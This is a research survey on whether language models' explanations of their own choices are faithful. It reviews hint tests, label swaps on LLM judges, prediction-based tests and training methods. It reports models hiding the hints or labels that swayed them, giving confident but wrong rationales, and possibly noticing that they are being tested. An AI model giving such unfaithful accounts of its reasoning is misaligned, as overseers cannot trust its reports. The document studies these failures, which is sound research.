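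In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) had models classify short texts, for example as positive or negative. For each text, they found the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer, and trained the model to name that word. An explanation passed if removing the named word changed the answer. On sentiment, the pass rate of the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. When the model instead learned to edit a text so that its answer would change, the rate rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the rate for such edits fell from 24.3% to 19.2%. Training on one style of explanation often helped with others, but only training to name a word carried over consistently to new tasks.

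Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to train models to explain their answers faithfully. They inserted a random word, such as "secretly", into a question or added a hint about the answer. The model then answered the altered question and explained its answer. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. The faithfulness score was the correlation, across many questions, between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

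For random words, the score rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. For hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same two figures for a different kind of training, so one pair may be an error. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but only poorly between kinds of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on random words, and the researchers found no such effect in the other direction or in Qwen.

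That other kind of training taught models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became much better at detecting this influence, but still tended not to mention the insertion when they explained an answer.

### Better explanations or better scores

A model can raise its score on a test of faithfulness without becoming more faithful. When Admoni and colleagues trained models with one method of estimating influence, the models' scores improved mostly on that method and not on the others.

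Admoni and colleagues argue that the training did not exploit quirks of one method, because a second way of comparing the influence scores also improved, although they had not trained on it. But this second measure used the same influence scores, so it would share their errors. The methods also agreed very little about which explanations were good. LIME and the gradient-based method chose the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, no more often than chance. Admoni and colleagues infer that the methods measure different kinds of importance. With so little agreement, a higher score under one method is poor evidence of faithfulness in general.

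Doi and colleagues addressed the same worry by examining the words their models named. A model trained on sentiment named words such as "hate" and "love" for sentiment, and "Iraq" and "Google" when it sorted news by topic. Doi and colleagues suggest that the model had not simply learned a fixed trick. This seems right, but anyone guessing which words matter to a topic would also name these, whatever had influenced the model.

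For the larger model on sentiment, removing even the most influential word changed the answer in only 30.4% of cases. Most of its answers did not depend on any single word, so no one-word explanation of them could have passed the test. Similarly, there may be no brief reason behind a model's moral placements, even when the prompt asks for one.

Cheah and colleagues checked whether their models had learned to copy large parts of the prompt, which would have made them more likely to mention an insertion, and found no sign of it. The explanations did get shorter, especially when they left the insertion out, and a short explanation is less likely to mention something by mistake. Another problem is that the researchers recorded which insertions changed the answer before training began, so a model that later stopped responding to an insertion could still earn a reward for mentioning it.

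Researchers can also train models to report their internal states directly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its own mechanisms better than another model could. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses the risk that such a report will be correct without depending on the state it describes. During training, researchers changed the model's internal signals so that a report was correct only if it followed the change. This made reports depend on those signals, but the improvement did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

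Many of the gains in these studies carried over to new questions, so memorised answers alone can't explain them. But the studies mostly don't show improvement on a test that works differently from the one used in training. Plunkett and colleagues come closest, because they compared the models' reports with weights the researchers had set and then confirmed from the models' choices. Their result covers only one kind of report, about attributes the researchers had listed in advance.

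### Statements without listed attributes

In the moral sort, nobody lists the attributes. Zheng and colleagues gave the models 140 sentences, and a rationale can appeal to anything in them. The closest substitute is the set of tags that the researchers gave each statement. Besides the moral concerns mentioned earlier, every statement has one main value from a list of 19, based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and some have tags for the problems of cooperation they raise. If *tᵢₖ* is 1 when statement *i* has tag *k* and 0 when it doesn't, an auditor could fit

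log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = Σ *βₖ*(*tᵢₖ* − *tⱼₖ*),

where *P* is the probability that the model ranks statement *i* above statement *j*. The rankings that Zheng and colleagues stored would be enough to try this.

A ranking would provide less data than its number of pairs suggests, because the pairs all follow from one list, whereas Freedman and Toni collected separate choices. The tags also reflect the researchers' view of what each statement is about. Two statements with the same tags get the same prediction, even if the model ranked one third and the other 137th because of a single word. The auditor should therefore first check how well the tags predict the ranks of statements left out of the fit. If they predict poorly, a mismatch with a rationale is very weak evidence that the rationale misstates what drove the choice.

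What drove a choice also depends on the alternative. Each drug had one competitor, whereas a statement in a ranking has 139. Care for others might explain why the civil liberties statement came below one about protecting people from physical harm, but not why it came below one about rewarding bold entrepreneurs. For a statement just inside the bottom column, the natural comparison is with the statement just outside it. That choice is also likely to be close, and Freedman and Toni found the most mismatches in close choices.

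The repair test needs no tags. Suppose a model's explanation for ranking the civil liberties statement near the bottom is that the principle lets people put their own freedom above the safety of others. An auditor could add "as long as this endangers nobody else" to the statement and have the model rank all 140 again. Following Rastogi, the auditor should also try an irrelevant phrase of the same length, and add both phrases to another low-ranked statement. With GPT-5.1, each version would need many runs, because its rankings vary so much between runs even when the statements stay the same.

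Testing several edits for each of 16 statements would take many rankings, and the rationales could help an auditor choose which edits to try first. Teofili and colleagues did something similar with database records. They collected the features that a model named most often under different prompts, then tested only those with the slower tools. The explanations were about as good as those from a full search and took as little as a tenth of the computation. A rationale can be useful in this way even if it is wrong, because the new rankings test it. But an auditor who tests only what the rationales mention will miss any influence they leave out, such as a statement's place in the list.

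## Whether irrelevant cues change a ranking and its explanation

A researcher can test for such omissions with a *cue*, a detail that is irrelevant to the merits of the options but may still change a choice. In a cue test, the researcher adds or changes a cue, leaves the options as they are, and has the model choose again. If the choice changes, the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions the cue.

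In the moral sort, for example, an auditor could add a note attributing the civil liberties statement to a panel of ethicists in one version and to an anonymous internet comment in the other. The model might rank the statement 5th in the first version and 137th in the second. Its first rationale might argue that civil liberties protect everyone and its second that they endanger public safety, with neither mentioning the note. Because the prompts differ only in the note, the auditor would not need a theory of the model's priorities to see that both rationales omit the note's effect on the ranking. With an inconsistent model such as GPT-5.1, this would again take many runs.

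### Hints in exam questions

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how they planted misleading features in prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts the answers followed a positional pattern, and in others an authority figure endorsed one of the answers. These features swayed the models, but the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering did not mention the features.

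In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on two models that reason before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight models, with 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, another disguised the answer as part of the question's metadata, and another told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Young then calculated

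acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its score in the earlier study. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit and the grading was more lenient, and because the model may have changed.

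The measured acknowledgement rate depends heavily on the grading method. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 97.3% when any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", counted. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but much less often presented the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer.

Models were least likely to acknowledge the hint that they had previously chosen the answer, doing so in 35.5% of cases. A model explaining its own ranking is in a similar position, because the request includes its choice.

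All these rates are for reasoning that comes before the answer. The final answer, which is closer to a rationale, mentioned the hint far less often. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the same pattern in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the final answer didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.5%.

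Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgement of the influence. That may be too strong, because the prompt told them to select an answer and didn't ask what influenced it. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the final text will miss most of the influence. If a model reasons before it ranks the moral statements, an auditor should read that reasoning as well as the 16 rationales.

Newer tests do more to establish that the hint caused the switch. If a model can't solve a problem, it is reasonable for it to follow a hint, and it might also pick the hinted option by luck. *CRoS* (2026) therefore uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and counts only switches to the wrong answer the hint suggests. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), excluding questions that models couldn't solve unaided roughly halved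 the rate at which they followed complex hints. All eleven models still followed simple hints without saying so, though some did it more than ten times as often as others. They rarely did this with complex hints, except for Qwen3.5-122B.

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The hint test classed at least 80% of the explanations from three small models as unfaithful. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning in these cases with an ellipsis, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint. In those cases, the reasoning had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

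This shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but not that it was honest. A model might read the professor's opinion, build an argument for the professor's answer, and then follow that argument. The argument would pass the ellipsis test without revealing that it came from the professor's opinion. The test also can't be applied to a rationale written after the choice.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 samples. They take the increase as a sign that the explanations are incomplete, since more attempts give the model more chances to include the hint. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its samples would also reach about 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Hints hidden in metadata or formatting showed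 no similar increase, which is more informative because it suggests that models almost never report some kinds of influence, however often they are asked.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is fair, but leaving out a cue that changed a placement is a serious flaw, even in a two-sentence rationale.

### Labels on competing texts

Developers often use one language model to judge the outputs of others. The judge compares two texts, picks the better one and gives a reason. This task resembles the moral sort more than an exam question does.

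In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They added an invented label to each text, such as the year it was written or whether its author was educated, and then swapped the two labels. Each judge stated its choice and then gave a brief reason. The table gives some of the results. The shift is the change in how often the judge picked the first text after the swap.

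| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift (percentage points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white | Answers | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Black or white | Answers | 0 | 25% |

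Swapping the years must have changed Claude 3 Haiku's verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories, but none of its reasons mentioned the year. A candid judge could have left the year out of some reasons, because it wouldn't decide every pair, but not out of all of them. For factual answers, a judge could have openly defended a preference based on the year, since an answer from 1950 may well be out of date.

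The last two rows show the opposite mismatch. Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping the labels had almost no overall effect on their choices. Mentioning a cue therefore doesn't prove that it affected the choice, and an auditor who rewarded every mention would overrate these explanations.

### The same summaries under five conditions

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, measured changes in the explanation as well as in the verdict. Their five judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared summaries of the same document under these conditions:

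1. **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
2. **Truth:** labels give the source of each summary, either a language model ("LLM") or older software that extracts sentences ("TradML").
3. **Flip:** the two labels change places.
4. **Placebo:** the summaries have credible-looking badges that say nothing about their quality.
5. **Reveal-After:** the judge gives a verdict with the flipped labels, then sees the original ones and judges again.

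The researchers had one language model write both summaries in most comparisons, to separate the effect of the labels from real differences in quality. The "TradML" label was therefore false in those comparisons, even in the Truth condition. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

In the notation used earlier, let *x* be the prompt without the cue, *c* the cue, *y* the ranking and *z* the explanation. A judge whose ranking ignores the cue satisfies

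*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*y* | *x*).

Tapwal and colleagues call a violation *outcome anchoring*. One measure of it is how much more often the judge reaches the verdict that the label favours than it does in the blind condition. For the explanation, they choose a measurable property *φ*, such as how closely the wording matches a label, and require that its average stay the same:

E[*φ*(*z*) | *x*, *c*] = E[*φ*(*z*) | *x*].

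They call a violation of this second condition *rationale anchoring*. A judge can satisfy the first condition by reaching the same verdict, but violate the second by defending that verdict in terms that suit the label.

The labels strongly affected the ranking when the judges were simply asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred the summary that had the "LLM" label in the Truth condition.

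| Judge | Blind | Truth | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 920 |

The paper's results conflict for the flipped labels, which should have been the clearest test. Its counts show every judge still choosing the original summary at least 750 times out of 1,000, but its breakdown of the shifts shows movement towards the other summary. A judge that favours the "LLM" label should favour the other summary when the labels are flipped, so if the counts are right, a simple preference for that label can't explain the Truth results.

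In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. The labels may have caused some of these changes, but a correction can also lead a model to reconsider, and Wu found that models readily give up their choices under pressure.

### When only the explanation changes

Tapwal and colleagues then looked at cases in which the verdict was the same with and without labels. They turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measured how far the labelled explanation was from the blind one:

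*δ* = (1 − cos(*z*_label, *z*_blind)) / 2.

The distance between two explanations is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are opposite. The average was between 0.75 and 0.81 across the judges, which the researchers describe as substantial rewriting. But a distance of 0.78 implies a cosine similarity of −0.56, which is surprisingly low for two short texts about the same pair of summaries. When the researchers instead padded a summary or made its tone more confident, the plain judges' average distances were only 0.13 to 0.18. The higher figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

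The researchers also measured whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or to one of the other label. When the verdict was unchanged, about 43% of Mistral's explanations were closer to the favoured label, compared with 25% to 35% of Llama's and at most about 10% each for Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr. In the more susceptible models, meaningless badges produced scores similar to those for real labels.

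The researchers interpret the higher scores as explanations shifting towards the label. That would be the most worrying result for an auditor, who couldn't detect the shift from a stable ranking. However, an explanation unrelated to either label would still be closer to one of them, so 43% is not obviously high. The second equation requires a comparison with explanations written without labels, but the reported results don't include scores for those explanations. The study shows that the two effects need separate measurements, but its evidence for the first is much better than for the second.

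### Writing the evidence before the ranking

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict. The judge cannot change the notes afterwards. It then uses only these notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, adds up the scores and justifies the result by referring to the notes.

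For comparison, the researchers also tried a prompt that told the judge to consider the same four criteria but did not lock any evidence. Judges often declared ties with both prompts, but never with the plain prompt. The table shows the number of ties in 1,000 comparisons.

| Judge | Criteria only, Blind | Criteria only, Truth | Locked evidence, Blind | Locked evidence, Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
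| Gemma-2-9B | 840 | 215 | 937 | 925 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 804 | 198 | 924 | 920 |
| Mistral-7B | 710 | 76 | 824 | 825 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 728 | 103 | 885 | 872 |
| Zephyr-7B | 735 | 128 | 897 | 895 |

The benefit of locked evidence does not seem to come only from frequent ties, which leave few verdicts to bias. Judges with the criteria-only prompt also declared many ties in the blind condition, but most of these disappeared once the labels were visible. With locked evidence, the ties remained and the other verdicts were split almost evenly. Gemma, for example, chose one summary 39 times and the other 36 times.

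The improvement is large, but the test was narrow. The judges were small, the paper gives no confidence intervals, and nearly all the pairs should have been judged ties. The judges overwhelmingly preferred language-model summaries to extracted ones, but the paper doesn't report which prompt they were given for that comparison. It is therefore unclear how well a judge with locked evidence recognises a real difference.

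Locking the evidence makes the verdict consistent with the notes, but the notes may not be faithful, because the judge can still see the labels while writing them. Suppose the "TradML" label makes a judge look harder for clumsy sentences in that summary. The judge will quote real clumsy sentences in its notes, score the summary accordingly, and cite the notes accurately in its justification, without mentioning the label. The even split of verdicts suggests that this had little effect on these pairs. A researcher could test for it directly by changing the labels only while the judge writes its notes and comparing the passages it quotes.

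Tapwal and colleagues describe resistance to cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. Faithfulness alone doesn't require such resistance, because if a judge relies on a label and cites the label in its explanation, the explanation should change when the label does.

Asking for evidence first also produces a different ranking. Gemma chose a winner every time with the plain prompt, but in only 63 of 1,000 blind comparisons with locked evidence. This helps someone who wants a better judge, since the human checkers also saw mostly ties. But having a model write notes and rank the statements again can't show an auditor why it ranked the civil liberties statement 137th under the prompt that Zheng and colleagues used. At best, the notes would explain the new ranking. The moral sort also allows no ties, so if a model gave 40 statements the same score in its notes, something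 else would have to decide their order.

### Reasons too general to identify the cue

In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (September 2026), Huo, Mehta and colleagues report a similar test of models that judge recorded speech. They changed one feature of a recording at a time and compared the models' preferences with those of 15 human listeners. A preference of 0.5 means no overall leaning towards the changed recording.

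| Change | Average of five judges | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Louder by 6 decibels | 0.578 | 0.612 |
| Richer wording with the same meaning | 0.707 | 0.547 |
| Happy instead of neutral delivery | 0.531 | 0.407 |
| Sad instead of neutral delivery | 0.403 | 0.217 |

Length didn't explain the preference for richer wording, because adding silence to the shorter sentence or repeating it didn't help it win. People liked louder speech too, but the researchers still count this preference as an error because volume doesn't improve the speech itself.

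The judges' reasons rarely named any of these features. They mostly used general terms such as "naturalness", "prosody" and "clarity", whatever the researchers had changed. One judge, UniSRM, never used a word for loudness in the reasons the researchers examined. Repetition was a partial exception. Four judges mentioned it in 5.7% to 27.9% of their reasons.

Loudness changed few verdicts, so it is not surprising that most reasons don't mention it. Richer wording had a much larger effect, so its omission is more telling. But counting only the reasons that name a cue can miss a good explanation. One judge preferred a neutral recording to a sad one. It didn't call the second voice sad, but described it as flatter and slower, with more pauses, which are features that make a voice sound sad.

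Huo and colleagues therefore call the reasons underspecified but don't conclude that they are unfaithful. They distinguish whether a reason agrees with the verdict from whether it identifies what changed the verdict. The reason "more natural" agrees with a preference for almost any recording, and "It promotes fairness" has the same weakness in the moral sort.

### When models stop following the cues

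A cue test can measure candour only if the cue changes some choices. If a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 500 questions, its acknowledgement rate is the share of those 200 cases in which its explanation mentions the hint. If a newer model switches on only two questions, its rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and if it never switches, the rate is undefined.

In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report from September 2025, Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated tests of whether a model's reasoning was faithful. It said its best earlier tests, including those by Chen and colleagues, relied on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models, so their results had stopped being meaningful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites this report, calls the difficulty the "vanishing signal problem", and proposes testing whether explanations help observers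 predict a model's choices instead.

A model that ignores the professor's opinion has become harder to mislead, but its explanations may be no more faithful than before, because the opinion had no influence for them to disclose. The same model might still follow an influence that nobody thought to plant, and leave that out of its explanation. Planted cues can also be conspicuous, and a model that recognises a hint as a test might ignore it there but follow similar hints in ordinary use. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often considered the possibility that it was being tested than earlier models did.

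Cue tests still expose omissions in some models' explanations. All eleven models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* followed simple hints without mentioning them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, across 15 models, answers still follow cues about which side someone prefers, and that models' openness about these cues depends on where and how they appear. A failed cue test is therefore still good evidence that an explanation left out something important, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it didn't. For the moral sort, an auditor could start by shuffling the list, since its order changes some models' rankings and shuffling doesn't add a suspicious label to any statement.

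## Whether reasons help predict a model's other choices

Prediction tests don't depend on swaying the model with a cue, so they still work when models ignore planted hints. Suppose a model ranks the civil liberties statement 137th and writes that personal freedom must give way to public safety. If it applies that rule elsewhere, someone who has read the explanation should be better at guessing how it ranks a statement about free expression against one about physical harm. *Simulatability gain* is how much better an observer predicts a model's other choices after reading its explanation.

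### Predicting answers to slightly changed cases

The best evidence that explanations carry information comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model read a description of a patient, said whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. It also answered a *counterfactual*, a version of the case with something changed, such as higher blood pressure and cholesterol. A second model, the observer, saw the original case, the first model's answer and the changed case. It guessed how the first model had answered the changed case, once without the explanation and once with it.

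The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six held records of patients, employees, bank customers and people in a 1994 census, and the seventh held dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. For the six sets of records, the changed case in each pair was another record that differed in at most two features. This avoided impossible combinations. When the researchers tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after forty.

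If *A₀* is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A₁* its accuracy with it, the simulatability gain is *A₁* − *A₀*. An observer that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the room that is left:

normalised gain = (*A₁* − *A₀*) / (1 − *A₀*).

If an observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A negative value means that the observer did worse with the explanation than without it.

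Every model's explanations helped observers predict its other choices, on average across five observers and all 7,000 pairs. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2 it was 34.7%, with the observers' accuracy rising from 72.5% to 82.1%. Larger Qwen3 models mostly scored higher than smaller ones, but across families there was no clear trend beyond a modest size.

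The explanations still left out much that an observer could have used. Some errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. But an observer that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with the measured gain of 35.6%.

Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that didn't occur. When a model had given the same answer to both cases, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. The two strongest observers made this mistake least and gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three. The difference remains after normalising, with gains of 23% to 24% for the strongest two and 33% to 36% for the others. A capable auditor might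 therefore learn less from a rationale than the headline figures suggest.

### A model's own explanation and another model's

An observer might read that a patient probably has no heart disease because the chest pain isn't typical of angina. This is sensible medicine, so it could help the observer predict the answers of almost any competent model. To test whether a model's own explanation helped more, Mayne and colleagues replaced it with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original case. The table gives the average normalised gain for the top three models in each family.

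| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Advantage (percentage points) | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

A model's own explanations help observers slightly more than outsiders' explanations do, and in every model family the difference is larger than sampling error would explain. Without this difference, the whole gain in prediction could have come from reasons that contain nothing specific to the model. Outsiders' explanations still gave observers about nine-tenths of the benefit.

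One pair of cases shows where the remaining tenth can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Claude put most weight on her low pay and junior position given her age and education. In the changed case, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers correctly predicted each model's new answer from that model's explanation, but got it wrong from the other model's explanation.

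Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge. Models that reason before answering can draw on that reasoning when they explain their answers, but the Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage. A simpler explanation could also be that a model given the same case again will tend to pick out the features it responded to before, as the experiments on self-prediction suggested. It wouldn't need a record of its earlier computation to do this.

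### Moral dilemmas

The normalised gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas, the lowest of the seven datasets. The advantage of a model's own explanation also shrank to 0.9 points on the dilemmas. Explanations of the dilemmas from six of the 18 models made observers less accurate, and the normalised gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%. The datasets differ in many ways besides their subject, so morality may not be the cause. But the dilemmas are the closest of the seven to a ranking of moral statements, so an auditor of such a ranking should expect a gain nearer to 6% than to the overall average.

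In one dilemma, a car could either continue into a concrete barrier, killing its four male occupants, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that keeping to the current course is generally preferable to swerving. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a principle of not taking active measures to harm others. When the genders were swapped, both models chose to swerve. Anyone who relied on their stated principles would have wrongly predicted that they would choose the barrier again. Both models chose the option that killed the men each time, which suggests that gender mattered. However, each model answered each version only once, so the switch could have been due to chance.

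Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers guess wrong after reading it. They give figures for ten models, and the share of explanations that were highly misleading ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B. The label is a little too strong, because the count includes cases in which the observers would have guessed wrong anyway.

### Explanations written after the answer

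These figures don't apply directly to reasons given after a choice. The researchers randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, and they don't report the two orders separately. An explanation given first can shape the answer, but the models in the moral sort gave their reasons after finishing the ranking. The explanations were also fairly detailed, averaging 135 words for the Qwen 3 models, and observers saw a list of the most important factors as well.

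Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested step-by-step reasoning written before an answer separately from justifications written after it. They collected both from three models answering yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge. Two other models then predicted the three models' answers to altered questions. Justifications raised the weaker predictor's average accuracy by 31.5 percentage points and the stronger one's by 15.6. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about as much.

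Much of this improvement came from the observers answering more often. They could decline a question, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. In one comparison with GPT-4's justifications, the stronger observer's accuracy rose from 62.2% to 80.7%. The share of questions it attempted rose from 74.5% to 91.0%, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 83.5% to 88.6%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen by about 10 points instead of 18.5.

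Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, who had to guess every time. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An auditor would have little reason to become that much more confident after reading a set of rationales.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the new question tested directly, but distracted participants in other cases. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

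A follow-up, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), found a much smaller benefit from justifications. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. For comparison, the researchers also used an outside tool that altered the passage to find the sentence that most influenced the answer. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

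| Model | Justification after the answer | Reasoning before the answer | Most influential sentence, from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 24.0 | 16.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.8 | 18.4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 | 22.3 | 14.7 |

Reasoning may have helped so much because it contains more information about the passage. When the observer read Llama's reasoning but predicted the other two models' answers, its accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average. For Qwen 3 models, however, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations predicted answers better than the much longer reasoning did. An explanation's benefit seems to depend heavily on how relevant it is to the next question.

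### When explanations don't help at all

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of odd behaviour in mostly real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to one in 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. The researchers collected thousands of such cases and recorded which edits to the prompt changed the behaviour.

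They then asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, after each response, why they had behaved as they did. Five observer models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict the effect of the edits with and without these post-hoc rationales. The rationales helped none of them. Training the Qwen models on explanations from earlier investigations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the Qwen models now gave confident, specific reasons that were often wrong.

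Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the earlier positive one because the tasks differed. A prediction from a patient's record depends on a few listed features that a model can name. Their own test was unusually hard because they looked for behaviour that was surprising and often mistaken. A model that could identify the parameter names as misleading would probably not have made the error, so a model that made it could hardly have reported those names as the cause.

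They also found no sign that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data to predict how edits would affect a model's behaviour, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The predictions were yes-or-no, so this result doesn't directly contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for explanations.

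One of the researchers' examples closely resembles the worry about the moral sort. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first in the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses. Someone who believed the stated reason would have expected the model to choose the show wherever it appeared.

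### Whether predictive value amounts to faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Even if that is right, an explanation can help without being faithful. Claude Opus 4.5 can't observe what happens inside GPT-5.2, yet explanations from other model families gave observers 88% of the gain they got from the GPT-5 models' own explanations. They helped because different models respond to many of the same features, and perhaps because any good defence of an answer makes observers less likely to expect the answer to change. Hong and Roth make a similar distinction and don't claim that the explanations they tested were faithful.

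The principle also has exceptions. GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which five people would die either way, and it wrote that it had picked the first option arbitrarily, only because it had to choose. If this was true, the explanation was faithful but did not help an observer predict the model's other choices. Asking the model the same question many times would be a better way to check whether the choice was arbitrary, since the model should then sometimes pick the other option.

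A prediction test can reveal an influence that an explanation omits only if that influence varies between cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000, giving her executive job as the main reason. It reversed its prediction when the record described a Black, divorced woman in the same job. The test exposed the omission because the two records differed in race and marital status, which the explanation had not mentioned. An influence that is the same in every case, such as the wording of a question, would never cause a prediction to fail.

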